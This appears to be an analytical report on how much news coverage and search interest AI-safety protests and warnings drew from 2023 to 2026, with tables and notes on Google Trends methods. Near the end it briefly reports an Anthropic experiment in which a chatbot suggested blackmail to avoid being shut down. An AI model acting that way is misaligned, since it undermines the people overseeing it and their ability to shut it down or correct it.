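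A bill before a legislature may help a protest get coverage. Oliver and Maney studied Madison over four years and found that protests about legislative issues got the most coverage. Most of the AI protests targeted a company or came before an international summit, so reporters had no vote to write about.

### Eight AI protests compared

The table compares eight protests on the features most likely to interest an editor. A news peg is a current event that gives journalists a reason to run a story now. The last column counts the outlets whose stories can be matched to each protest, including outlets that rewrote another's story. The counts may miss some stories.

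| Protest | People | What was new | Law broken | Personal cost | Duration | Target | News peg | Outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels, May 2023 | 5 | Month-old group | No | Low | One day | Microsoft | Altman's tour of Europe | 2 |
| Seven cities, October 2023 | 30–40 in San Francisco | Several countries at once | No | Low | One day | AI companies, governments | Bletchley Park summit | 0 |
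| OpenAI, February 2024 | No figure | Little | No | Low | One afternoon | OpenAI | Its military work | 7 |
| Thirteen countries, May 2024 | About 20 in London | More countries | No | Low | One day | Governments | Seoul summit | 2 |
| Sit-ins, autumn 2024 | No figure | Stop AI's first blockades | Yes | Risk of arrest | Repeated | OpenAI | None clear | 0 |
| Chained doors, February 2025 | At least 3 | Chained doors | Yes | Arrest, later a trial | One day | OpenAI | Balaji's death | 3 |
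| Google DeepMind, June 2025 | About 60 | Mock trial | No | Low | One day | Google DeepMind | Missing safety report | 1 |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | 3 | Fasts at AI companies | No | Danger to health | Up to 30 days | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | None clear | 13 |

Protests that involved more personal sacrifice, lasted longer or were more novel appear to have received more coverage, but this pattern comes mostly from the hunger strikes. Without them, the most widely covered protest is a lawful one that lasted an afternoon and required little sacrifice. Personal sacrifice was not enough by itself to attract coverage, since Reichstadter's first days without food produced no known story. The comparison by duration is also uneven, because newsrooms have thirty times as many days to publish during a month-long protest as during a one-day demonstration.

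Law-breaking and the fame of the target explain little of the difference in coverage. Three outlets covered one of the two illegal protests, and none covered the other. OpenAI was the most famous AI company throughout the period, yet seven outlets covered one protest there, three covered another, and none covered a third. The target's fame could still matter, because the table has no protests against obscure companies for comparison.

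Protests seem to get more coverage when their news peg is something a company is doing now. Seven outlets covered the protest pegged to OpenAI's work with the military, while two covered the protest pegged to one summit and none covered the protest pegged to the other. But only the Islington Tribune covered the protest over DeepMind's missing safety report, which was also a concrete complaint about a company.

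Two pairs of protests allow a fairer comparison. In one pair, PauseAI held lawful protests in several countries shortly before the Bletchley Park summit and again before the Seoul summit. TIME and Wired covered the Seoul protests, but no outlet can be matched to the Bletchley Park ones. The Seoul protests took place in more countries, which could explain the difference, but it could also be that a couple of reporters took an interest.

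The other pair took place outside OpenAI. The lawful protest in February 2024 got coverage from more than twice as many outlets as the blockade in February 2025. This does not prove that blocking doors put reporters off, because the lawful protest was on a Monday and the blockade was on a Saturday, when newsrooms have fewer staff. Oliver and Maney found that Monday protests in Madison got more coverage, though the explanation there was that the state legislature did little on Mondays.

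The table has seven features and eight protests. A statistical model with one effect for each feature plus a baseline would have eight unknowns, so it could fit the eight outlet counts perfectly even if they had been shuffled at random. A perfect fit therefore wouldn't show which features drew coverage. Wouters could separate the effect of size from that of disruption because he had 4,582 protests, 497 of which made the news.

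The protests were also too small to show whether crowd size affects coverage. An editor who would send a crew to a protest of 5,000 people may treat crowds of 5 and 60 the same. In Brussels, about 63 per cent of protests drew 100 people or fewer, and the few that drew more than 500 accounted for about 80 per cent of all demonstrators.

### Was the coverage outsized?

At least one supporter claimed in 2023 that the protests were getting outsized media attention, citing the one outside Altman's talk at University College London. Two or three protesters got into a headline in The Verge, which is remarkable coverage for a group that size. But reporters had come to hear Altman, and The Verge would probably have covered his talk even if nobody had protested.

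The share of all protests that got any coverage is a better test. In PauseAI's record of its first nine months, five or six of the fifteen protests (33 to 40 per cent) got coverage. That is far above the 6.9 per cent for the local paper in Washington and a little below the 44 per cent for standard protest forms in Madison's two papers.

The comparison favours PauseAI, because a story in any outlet in the world counted as a success, while the researchers searched only a few named outlets. Suppose that each of 15 outlets has a 3 per cent chance of covering a given protest, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one covers it is

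1 − 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 0.37, or 37 per cent.

PauseAI's rate is therefore about what we would expect if 15 outlets had each decided independently and been as selective as the national paper in Washington. In practice outlets copy one another, which would lower the expected rate. PauseAI's crowds were also smaller than many in the police records, so matching the coverage rates of those protests would still be a good result.

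National or international outlets covered three of the fifteen protests: those in Brussels, at University College London, and at OpenAI in February 2024. That is impressive coverage for protests of this size, although Altman's visit to Europe helped two of them get it. The claim of outsized coverage is true of only a few protests.

Dividing the number of stories by the number of protesters makes almost any tiny protest look successful. In Brussels, two outlets covered a protest of five people, or 0.4 outlets per person. A march of 100,000 people that produced 1,000 stories would score 0.01, one-fortieth of the Brussels figure, even though it would have reached far more readers.

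The ratio of stories to protesters is misleading because coverage does not rise in proportion to the crowd. One reporter can cover five people or 5,000 with a single article. If stories grow with the square root of turnout, for example, a crowd 100 times larger gets 10 times as many stories, but only a tenth as many per person. People also calculate the ratio only for protests that got at least one story. If ten groups of five people protest and only one gets covered, with two stories, that group's ratio is 0.4 but the average across all ten is 0.04.

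Nobody appears to have compared coverage of AI protests with coverage of equally small protests about other causes in the same cities and months, using the same list of outlets. Such a comparison could show whether AI protests got unusual coverage.

### The larger marches of 2026

Crowds grew in 2026, which might have shown whether their small size had been limiting coverage. The London march in February drew about 300 people at its peak, about five times as many as the DeepMind protest the previous summer. The organisers put the day's total at 500, including a public discussion afterwards. About 200 people marched in San Francisco in March. Estimates for a second march there in July range from 200 to 400, but only dozens came to a protest in September.

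If low turnout was the main obstacle to coverage, the number of stories should have risen over the first three marches and fallen in September. If novelty mattered more, the second large march in San Francisco should have got less coverage than the first. If the year's AI news was responsible, the number of stories should have followed the news even when turnout fell, which makes September the most useful case. None of these predictions has been properly tested, because there is no published count of stories for any of the four protests.

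The identifiable coverage does not suggest that a few hundred protesters guarantee a large media response. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* covered the London march at length, but Transformer specialises in AI and its readers already follow the subject. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) covered the July march there for the local site Mission Local, mostly in photographs. Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, also reported on one of the July marches, so interest was not purely local.

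Another AI story dominated headlines in the week of the London march, according to Transformer. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, and OpenAI replaced it as the supplier of AI for the American military's classified systems. The dispute could have helped the marchers, since McCarthy and colleagues found that protests do better when their issue is already in the news. It could also have hurt them by taking up reporters' time and space.

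The marchers made little use of this news peg. One PauseAI speaker mentioned the dispute and warned about autonomous weapons, but the protesters Transformer's reporter asked had not been following it. Social Change Lab research seen by Transformer found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Several headlines about PauseAI's most widely covered protest had also led with military work. A march focused on weapons might have attracted more reporters, but they might have written less about extinction.

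The larger crowd also brought more causes. PauseAI organised the London march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Protesters talked about data centres, water use and the theft of artists' work, and one speaker barely mentioned AI. Even if coverage grew with turnout, coverage of AI risk may have grown less.

Kaufmyn's week in jail in August 2026 is the clearest evidence against turnout as the main cause of coverage. She was one person, and her case received international coverage within days. Going to jail was a serious personal sacrifice, her sentence was supposedly a first, and a warning from AI researchers that month gave reporters a reason to cover it. The case shows that AI protest could get wide coverage in 2026 without a crowd, but it doesn't show which of these advantages mattered most.

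## Whether the protests made people search for AI risk

It is unknown whether the protests made people search for AI risk. Kaufmyn's jailing made the news in several countries, but news coverage does not show that readers wanted to know more. A rise in searches would be better evidence. No published study appears to compare searches, or views of Wikipedia articles, with the dates of the AI protests. The one reported rise in searches that overlaps with a protest began more than three weeks before it. The usual tool for checking whether protests lead to searches works badly for groups this small.

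### How the Google Trends index works

Google Trends is a free tool that shows how interest in a search term changes over time. It does not give the number of searches. Google takes a term's share of all searches in one place and period, and scales it so that the highest point on the chart is 100:

index = 100 × (k ÷ N) ÷ m

Here k is the number of searches for the term in a given day or week, N is the total number of searches in that period, and m is the highest value of k ÷ N for any term on the chart. Google rounds the result to a whole number.

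The table uses invented numbers, with the same total number of searches every week, to show what this does to a small group.

| Week (invented data) | Searches for "PauseAI" | Searches for "ChatGPT" | "PauseAI" index beside "ChatGPT" | "PauseAI" index alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | 500 | 48 million | 0 | 10 |
| One week before | 600 | 50 million | 0 | 12 |
| Protest | 5,000 | 49 million | 0 | 100 |
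| One week after | 1,000 | 50 million | 0 | 20 |

Searches for "PauseAI" rise more than eightfold in the week of the protest, to 5,000. On a chart with "ChatGPT", which has 50,000,000 searches, the index for "PauseAI" is 100 × 5,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.01, which rounds to 0. "PauseAI" would need 250,000 searches in a week for its index to round up to 1. On a chart of its own, the same term jumps from 12 to 100, but it would also do that if searches had risen from 6 to 50, so a score of 100 does not mean that a large number of people searched.

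West (2020) encountered the rounding problem in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* when he compared worldwide searches for five Bavarian towns. Next to Munich, the small town of Arnstorf scored 0 throughout 2019. He solves this by comparing a rare term with a somewhat more popular one, comparing that with a still more popular one, and multiplying the ratios. In the invented example, getting from "PauseAI" to "ChatGPT" takes four steps, each to a term ten times as popular. Rounding at each step would leave an error of about 20 per cent in the final ratio, which is small enough to detect an eightfold rise.

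### Noise, ambiguous names and the choice of dates

West's method needs Google to return some data for the rare term, and often it returns none. Google shows 0 when too few people search for a term, so a row of zeros means few searches rather than none. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) points out that Google does not disclose the threshold. In the paper's data on flu-related terms, the number of zeros rose by 40 per cent at the start of 2024, so a researcher who downloads figures for the 2023 protests now may find less than one who looked at the time.

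The index is noisy for terms just above the threshold because Google calculates it from a random sample of searches. Google does not publish the size of the sample. If it were 1 search in 100, the sample would include about 50 of 5,000 searches for "PauseAI", give or take 7. It would include about 5 of an ordinary week's 500 searches, give or take 2, an error of more than 40 per cent.

The errors can be large even for fairly common terms. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, downloaded ten years of Brazilian searches for "GDP Growth" three times. Two of the downloads had a correlation of only 0.496, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging solved most of the problem, since two averages, each of seven downloads, had a correlation of 0.92. Researchers have to collect the downloads on different days, because Google stores each result for 24 hours.

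Google also adds small random fluctuations to the data to protect people's privacy, and warns that one-off spikes in rarely searched terms are not evidence of real searches. A successful protest by a little-known group would produce the same kind of spike.

The groups' names are as ambiguous on Google Trends as in news archives, because a term there covers every search that contains its words, in any order and alongside other words. Even "AI risk" would include a bank employee's searches about using AI to approve loans. Google also offers "topics", which combine spellings and languages and separate different meanings, but a small group may not have one. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, a guide for health researchers, recommends excluding ambiguous terms.

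Extending the chart to five years can also move the peak to a different date, according to Google News Initiative, Google's training programme for journalists. *Dynamic patterns of healthy lifestyle awareness after COVID-19*, a study of Indonesian searches, reports that Google gives weekly figures instead of daily ones for periods of several years. If searches for a group reach seven times their usual level for one day and then return to normal, the weekly total is only about 1.9 times the usual (13 ÷ 7). Limiting the chart to one city makes a local protest easier to see but produces more zeros.

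### What a fair test would involve

A researcher could avoid many of these problems by choosing the method before looking at any charts. The plan would specify the protests, search terms, country and number of days to examine. It would separate names such as "PauseAI" and "Guido Reichstadter", which measure curiosity about the protesters, from phrases such as "AI extinction", which measure interest in AI risk. The researcher would then average several downloads of the search data and compare the days after each protest with the same weekdays in the four weeks before it.

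Without a plan fixed in advance, an analysis of search data is likely to find an apparent effect by chance. Ten protests and four search terms give 40 comparisons. If each has a 5 per cent probability of looking significant by chance, and they are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. An activist who checked all 40 charts and published only the best one would usually appear to show an effect, even if the protests had none.

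Few of the protests have a clean baseline, because only three of the fifteen on PauseAI's early list came after four weeks without another. These were the first at Google DeepMind, the September protest at Meta and the February protest at OpenAI. PauseAI had only just started when the DeepMind protest took place, so searches for its name had no useful baseline. The OpenAI protest is the best of the three to test, since it followed more than three months without a listed protest and got the most coverage.

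The researcher would also have to check for other news that could explain a rise in searches, such as a summit or the book published during the hunger strikes. That check can miss an event, so it would help to repeat the calculation for dates with no protest. If a rise of the same size appears on one in five of those dates, the rise on a protest day is weak evidence that the protest caused it.

### Evidence from climate marches and Wikipedia

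The closest published test concerns much larger protests. Sisco, Pianta and colleagues (2021), in *Global climate marches sharply raise attention to climate change*, examined searches about climate change in 46 countries and found that global marches had a strong effect on searches compared with United Nations climate conferences and abnormal temperatures. When they controlled for the amount of climate news each week, the results suggested that the marches increased searches partly through media coverage, as the AI protesters hoped their own actions would.

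Grist (2019) reported that American searches for climate change peaked in the week of 20 September 2019, when millions of young people around the world skipped school to protest. The largest AI protest between 2023 and 2025 drew only about 60 people. If searches rose in proportion to turnout, a protest of 60 would have one fifty-thousandth the effect of a strike by 3 million. Searches may not follow turnout that closely, particularly when an unusual protest gets a lot of coverage. Still, the climate result does not show that a few dozen people can measurably increase searches.

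Wikipedia page views are a simpler measure, because Wikipedia publishes each article's daily count without rescaling it to 100. *Wikipedia Page View Reflects Web Search Trend* (Yoshida, Arase and colleagues, 2015) found that page views closely follow searches for frequently searched terms. The names of small protest groups are not frequently searched, so the two measures may agree less well for those names.

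Interest in a protest's cause can also rise without interest in the protest itself. *Black Lives Matter in Wikipedia* (2016) describes a week in late June 2015 when views rose for the articles on the deaths of Freddie Gray and Michael Brown, two Black Americans, but not for the articles on the mass protests their deaths had led to. Wikipedia has articles on both PauseAI and the risk of extinction from AI, so anyone could compare their daily views around a protest, but nobody appears to have published the comparison.

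### The rise in searches in summer 2025

An online forum user noticed that interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" on Google Trends rose sharply on 5 June, stayed high until 1 August, and returned to its earlier steady growth on 2 August. The year was almost certainly 2025, because someone in the discussion suggested that the cause was a consultation the European Commission opened on 6 June 2025.

PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind on 30 June cannot have started the rise in searches, which had begun 25 days earlier. It probably did not keep searches high for longer either, because nobody has reported a second increase after 30 June, and a couple of articles in a local paper are unlikely to have caused a month of extra searches. The politicians' letter to Demis Hassabis, which got much wider coverage, came four weeks after searches had fallen.

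The consultation asked for views on the European Union's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for choosing job applicants. Anyone who searched for "high risk AI" would have added to the count for "AI risk", even if their search had nothing to do with extinction. The consultation could therefore explain the rise in searches, but the dates fit poorly. Searches rose the day before it opened. One participant in the discussion also pointed out that the sudden fall did not match a six-week consultation, which would have ended on 18 July. The Commission had also aimed the consultation at selected groups, which makes a large public response less likely.

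The pattern of the rise suggests a fault in the data. Searches about a news event usually jump and then fade, but these figures stayed high for 58 days and then dropped overnight. The figures for both terms also changed on the same dates, as they would if Google had changed its method and later reversed the change.

Google Trends has apparently had faults of this kind. In *Correcting the Signal*, TickerTrends, a company that supplies search data to investors, reports that unrelated terms surged together in mid-October, apparently also in 2025. It blamed a change in Google's sampling or scaling, though it was advertising its own correction at the time. Assertive Media, a marketing agency, suspects that searches made by AI systems are inflating the index. Google's AI Mode, launched in 2025, turns one question into many searches, but Google says it removes those searches from Trends, and the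 agency's evidence is mainly charts that look odd.

One way to check for a fault in Google's data is to download search figures for unrelated phrases, such as "fire risk" and "food safety", for the same dates. If they also rose on 5 June and fell on 2 August, a fault probably caused the changes. If only the AI terms changed, a cause in the news would be worth looking for. No such check appears to have been published, so the rise remains unexplained.

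### Sign-ups, donations and polls

The groups' own records might reveal interest too small for Google Trends to detect. PauseAI's sign-up page for the London march of February 2026 listed 227 people, more than twice as many as for the DeepMind protest. But the figures do not show how many of them had read a news story, and others will have been existing members or their friends. PauseAI UK also holds conferences close to its protests because people sign up more readily for a conference, and it can then invite them to the protest. Its organisers expect progress in AI itself to bring in most of their new members.

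The growth rate of PauseAI UK's protests is uncertain. The group claims that attendance has doubled about every seven months, which matches the increase from about 20 people at Bletchley Park to about 300 at the 2026 march. But roughly half the marchers came with the co-organisers, Pull the Plug, and counting only the other 150 or so gives a doubling time of more than nine months.

Donations are no more helpful. PauseAI says it has received about $600,000 since it started in 2023, but no public record lists donations by date, so we can't check whether they rose after a protest. The Future of Life Institute is its largest funder, so the total is a poor guide to how many members of the public gave money. A weekly count of first-time small donors would be more useful. Visits to PauseAI's website would need careful interpretation because its free Google advertising could also bring people to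 the site.

No pollster appears to have published a poll asking people whether they had heard of PauseAI or Stop AI. Caltech (2026) asked a similar question in March 2026, when it surveyed 2,187 registered American voters with the polling company YouGov. The survey asked which of ten technology and AI companies they had heard of, but it didn't ask about any protest groups.

Polls about a pause measure opinion rather than searches. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67 per cent of 1,509 American adults favoured temporarily pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. The survey ran from 30 July to 4 August 2025, a month after the DeepMind protest. The question told people that "some experts" had proposed a pause, so they could agree without having heard of any campaign for one.

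An awareness poll would also need a large sample. If 1 per cent of adults had heard of PauseAI, a survey of 1,500 would include about 15 of them. Surveys of that size before and after a protest could not reliably detect an increase from 1 to 1.5 per cent. Pollsters would also need to ask about an invented group, since some people claim to recognise groups that do not exist.

### Why a widely read story may not lead to searches

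Many readers of a news story have no reason to search, because the story has already told them what happened and why. Those who want more can click a link in the article, ask a chatbot or look for a video, none of which adds to the index for ordinary Google searches. Others see only the headline. Some headlines about the OpenAI protest of February 2024 focused on the military, and might have led these readers to search for "OpenAI Pentagon" without coming across PauseAI or the argument about extinction.

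Even a story with a large audience can therefore produce very few searches for a group's name. Suppose 100,000 people read about a protest and 1 in 1,000 then searches for "PauseAI". That makes 100 extra searches, the same as the difference between the two quiet weeks in the invented example. A researcher could not tell from the chart whether the increase was ordinary variation.

Some searches do not help the protesters. People may want to check a claim they think is ridiculous, or find out whether a protest is blocking their way to work. A rise in searches for "Stop AI" in late November 2025, for example, could have come from people reading about the lockdown at OpenAI.

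If searches for AI risk did not rise, that would be evidence that Trazzi's hunger strike had not aroused wide public interest, but it would not show whether the strike had put pressure on Google DeepMind, which was his aim.

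## How protest coverage compares with attention from other sources

Warnings from famous people have had much more prominent coverage than the protests. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28*, a newsletter reviewing the American non-profit's work in 2023, names eleven news organisations that covered its statement on the risk of extinction. They include the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times, which put the story on its front page. None of the eleven is among the thirteen outlets matched to the hunger strikes of September 2025. Counting outlets would still rank the strikes higher, because it gives a rewrite on Gadget Review the same weight as a front-page story in the New York Times.

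The lists also differ in how complete they are. The thirteen outlets are all those that could be matched to the strikes, however small. An organisation that can mention the New York Times has little reason to list the small websites that copied the story, so the real gap is probably much wider than the difference between the counts.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Six months later, the institute claimed more than 30,000 signatures and "worldwide media coverage".

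Within days, a supporter had made a partial list of eight outlets that covered the letter, including the BBC, the New York Times and the American television networks ABC, CBS and NBC. No American network is known to have covered the hunger strikes. The letter also led to further stories. TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of stopping AI development, who thought the letter asked for too little. A Fox News reporter raised the danger of extinction at a White House press briefing.

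Journalists were still writing about the letter in September, when MIT Technology Review published *What's changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023). Because the institute had asked for a six-month pause, reporters had a date on which to check whether anyone had complied. PauseAI's one-day demonstrations gave them no later date to report on, but Stop AI's court case did, and coverage of it continued for more than six months, though mostly in local outlets.

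The institute's newsletter gives a rough measure of public interest. It reported more than 27,000 subscribers in its 31 March issue, *Don't Look Up!* (Jones, 2023), and more than 40,000 in the issue marking six months since the letter, a rise of nearly half. This rise may understate the letter's effect, because some people may already have subscribed because of it by 31 March. But interest in AI was growing quickly that year, and some of the new subscribers would have come anyway.

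### The claim that searches rose 614 per cent

Another claim about the letter's effect is that searches on ChatGPT's safety rose by 614 per cent afterwards. It is unclear who first made the claim, which search terms it covers or which dates it compares, so nobody can repeat the calculation.

The number itself offers a clue. If a term's score on Google Trends rises from 14 to 100, the increase is

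(100 − 14) ÷ 14 = 6.14, or 614 per cent.

Someone may have compared the peak, which scores 100 on any chart, with an earlier day that scored 14. This is a guess, but it would explain such an exact figure. The figure would also be less precise than it looks, because Google rounds its scores. A score of 14 can mean anything from 13.5 to 14.5, so the true increase could be between about 590 and 640 per cent.

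Even a correct percentage would not show how many people searched. A rise from 140 to 1,000 searches a day is a 614 per cent increase, and so is a rise from 1.4 million to 10 million. The starting figure for March 2023 could easily have been low, because few people had any reason to ask whether ChatGPT was safe before it was released in late 2022.

The choice of dates matters too. The institute counts the letter's six months from 22 March, but Fortune's early report appeared a week later. ChatGPT was gaining users quickly, which would have increased searches for nearly every question about it. A fair comparison would show whether searches about its safety grew faster than other ChatGPT searches.

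At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary block on ChatGPT over privacy, so someone who then searched "is ChatGPT safe" may have been worried about personal data and never have heard of the letter. The 614 per cent claim is therefore weak evidence that the letter made people curious about AI risk, and it cannot serve as a benchmark for protests.

### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

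Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google at the start of May 2023 and began to warn publicly about the technology. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 24,827 English-language articles about systems such as ChatGPT and found a surge in stories about regulation and security in the week of 7 May. They suggest that a White House meeting with technology executives on 4 May might have caused it. Hinton's warnings came within days of that meeting, so weekly totals cannot show how much of the surge was due to him. The study links neither of the two surges it discusses to the pause letter, but it presents them only as examples.

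At the end of the month, Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put the total at more than 350 signatories. The pause letter had over 1,000 early signatories, but now Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were warning about their own products, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

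The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". A reporter could quote the whole statement in one paragraph and could hardly describe it without mentioning extinction. By contrast, none of the six known headlines about PauseAI's protest at OpenAI in February 2024 mentioned extinction.

In a newsletter published the same day, CNN (2023) complained that news organisations had treated the statement as "just another headline" and that some major ones had left it off their home pages. The front page of the New York Times was therefore the best placement the statement got and was not typical. CNN was arguing for more urgent coverage of AI, and it did not say how many home pages it had checked.

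Some coverage was critical. A commentator in Fortune (2023) objected that the statement, like the pause letter, drew attention away from existing harms such as propaganda and bias. A week later, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) with John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin, quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract from their own practices. Mecklin thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the technology's dangers seriously.

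Governments responded publicly to the statement. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the government was looking at the issue "very carefully", and reporters asked the White House press secretary about the statement. The president of the European Commission later quoted it in full in her annual State of the Union speech.

### A summit, a book and a second statement

The British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was news because governments attended it. Several, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for "catastrophic" harm. But many stories about a summit are about who did or didn't attend and what the host country gained, so counting every story would overstate the attention given to AI risk.

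Xian and colleagues classified 31 per cent of British articles under regulation and security, compared with less than 16 per cent of US articles. Their data run until 18 November 2023, so they cover the summit. Hosting the summit may not explain Britain's higher share, because the Canadian share was 35 per cent and Canada had not hosted one.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025, while Guido Reichstadter was fasting outside Anthropic. A book gives reporters a reason to interview its authors for months, and Yudkowsky and Soares were still giving interviews in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* mentions a recent conversation between one of them and the YouTube presenter Hank Green. The book also appeared in news about the man accused of attacking Altman's home, as an online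 account in his name had posted about it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Signatories included AI researchers, royalty and politicians from opposing parties. The institute had also run the pause letter, so comparing the number of stories about each would help show whether this kind of appeal loses its novelty. In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, CNN was already referring to "all of the other warnings we have seen in recent months".

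### How much AI news is about AI risk

Letters and protests compete for a small part of the news about AI. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used GDELT to find English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They could read 42,853 of them, and used an AI model to identify those that reported harms and categorise the harms. Of the 16,312 that did, 7.24 per cent mentioned an existential risk, meaning human extinction, loss of control over AI, or AI acting against human interests.

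That comes to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 per cent of all the AI articles they read. The model will have made mistakes, but Allaham and colleagues kept only categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the harms that human readers had identified. If it found exactly 70 per cent in this category, the true share would be about 4 per cent, or less if it also flagged some articles wrongly.

Other studies report much higher shares, but they measure something broader.

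| Study | Articles examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 on AI that reported harms | Extinction, loss of control and similar risks | 7.2% |
| The same study, recalculated | 42,853 on AI | The same | About 2.8% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 7,893 American articles that reported harms | AI safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% |
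| Xian and colleagues | 24,827 on generative AI | Regulation and security | 16% |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 on AI | Any language of danger | 37.7% before ChatGPT, 44.8% after |

The 20 per cent figure comes from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). Its category includes extinction but also ordinary failures, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about those failures, while right-leaning ones wrote more about mass harm and extinction. The 27-country study found a similar divide, with existential risk in 9.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent from left-leaning ones. By region, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 per cent, and lowest in Africa.

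Xian and colleagues' category covers topics ranging from phishing to European law. Their collection also includes more than 3,000 items from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. A campaign group that counted such items as news could increase its coverage total by paying to distribute a press release.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) used the broadest measure, in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They took articles published by 18 popular news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release, and used software to find sentences containing words associated with danger, weapons, crime or deception, so a story about students cheating with ChatGPT could count. In a sample of these sentences that they read themselves, the proportion presenting a broad or unspecified threat from AI roughly doubled after the release,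 from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's judgement and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's.

Their figures also show why the spring of 2023 was a good time to publish a warning. After ChatGPT's release, the 18 sites went from an average of 132 AI articles a month to 842. Multiplying by the shares in the table gives about 50 articles a month with some language of danger before the release and 377 after. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, the second figure would still have been 317. About four-fifths of the increase therefore came from the growth of AI news as a whole, and a fifth from a greater emphasis on danger. The pause letter appeared during that growth, so an excess count for the letter based on the four weeks before it would include some of the attention that ChatGPT was already attracting.

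*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, found that articles about short-term risks increased the most after ChatGPT's release, while those about long-term risks, including threats to humanity's existence, rose more modestly. Most of the articles made no central argument about risk.

The 27-country study found 1,180 articles on existential risk, or about 35 a month. But Allaham and colleagues could open only about a quarter of the articles they had found, mainly because of paywalls and dead links. If existential risk was equally common in the rest, the outlets they studied published about 130 such articles a month, or a little over four a day. By that estimate, PauseAI's protest at OpenAI, with seven matched outlets, produced less than two days' worth of ordinary coverage of AI risk, even if every story about it discussed extinction. The comparison is rough because the outlets differ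 and monthly coverage varied widely.

The research also leaves out some of the most influential newspapers. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded sites that required a subscription, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, which both covered the extinction statement. Allaham and colleagues could not collect many articles because of paywalls. The studies are therefore a better guide to what people could read for free than to what politicians and executives read.

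The protesters' other complaints get more news coverage than existential risk. In the 27-country study, about 25 per cent of the articles that reported harms mentioned economic harms such as job losses, more than three times the share that mentioned existential risk. This may be one reason stories about AI protests shift towards work and copyright, since reporters, readers and some protesters are already thinking about those subjects.

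### Paid videos

Some campaigners now pay people who already have an audience instead of relying on news coverage. Videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British group founded by Andrea Miotti, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A single paid collaboration with another YouTube channel got 1.6 million, nearly 200 times as many. An episode that ControlAI sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science programme, got 1.8 million.

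The 200-fold difference mostly reflects how many subscribers each channel already had, not how interesting the message was. Many SciShow viewers watch whatever it publishes and would have watched an episode on another subject that day. ControlAI paid to reach those viewers. The episode may have brought the channel no extra views, but nearly all of its views may have been extra attention for AI risk, since those viewers had not gone looking for the subject.

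The Future of Life Institute is also paying for videos. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) listed content creators and influencers among the people it worked with to raise awareness. The institute has since set up a programme that has funded 30 projects, with planned spending of $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, trained about a dozen established creators, who had to devote 60 per cent of their output during that time to AI's effects on society.

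Michaël Trazzi's film about the hunger strikes cost about 16 cents per view. At that rate, the 1.6 million views from ControlAI's collaboration would cost about $250,000. The fee ControlAI paid is not public, but if it was lower than that, the collaboration was cheaper per view than the film. This comparison treats views of the two videos as equal and leaves out the strikes themselves, which the film depended on.

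View counts are weak evidence of what people learned. Creators backed by these groups don't always discuss extinction. Some videos explain how quickly AI is improving, or describe an experiment in which a system behaved unexpectedly. The fellowship's 60 per cent could include videos about automation at work. Green told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted his audience to hear a variety of opinions.

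Titles can matter as much as content. Drew Spartz, who runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested resorting to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. If one word can make that much difference, a high view count may reflect a frightening title more than an interest in AI risk. The protesters had less control over their headlines because editors wrote them.

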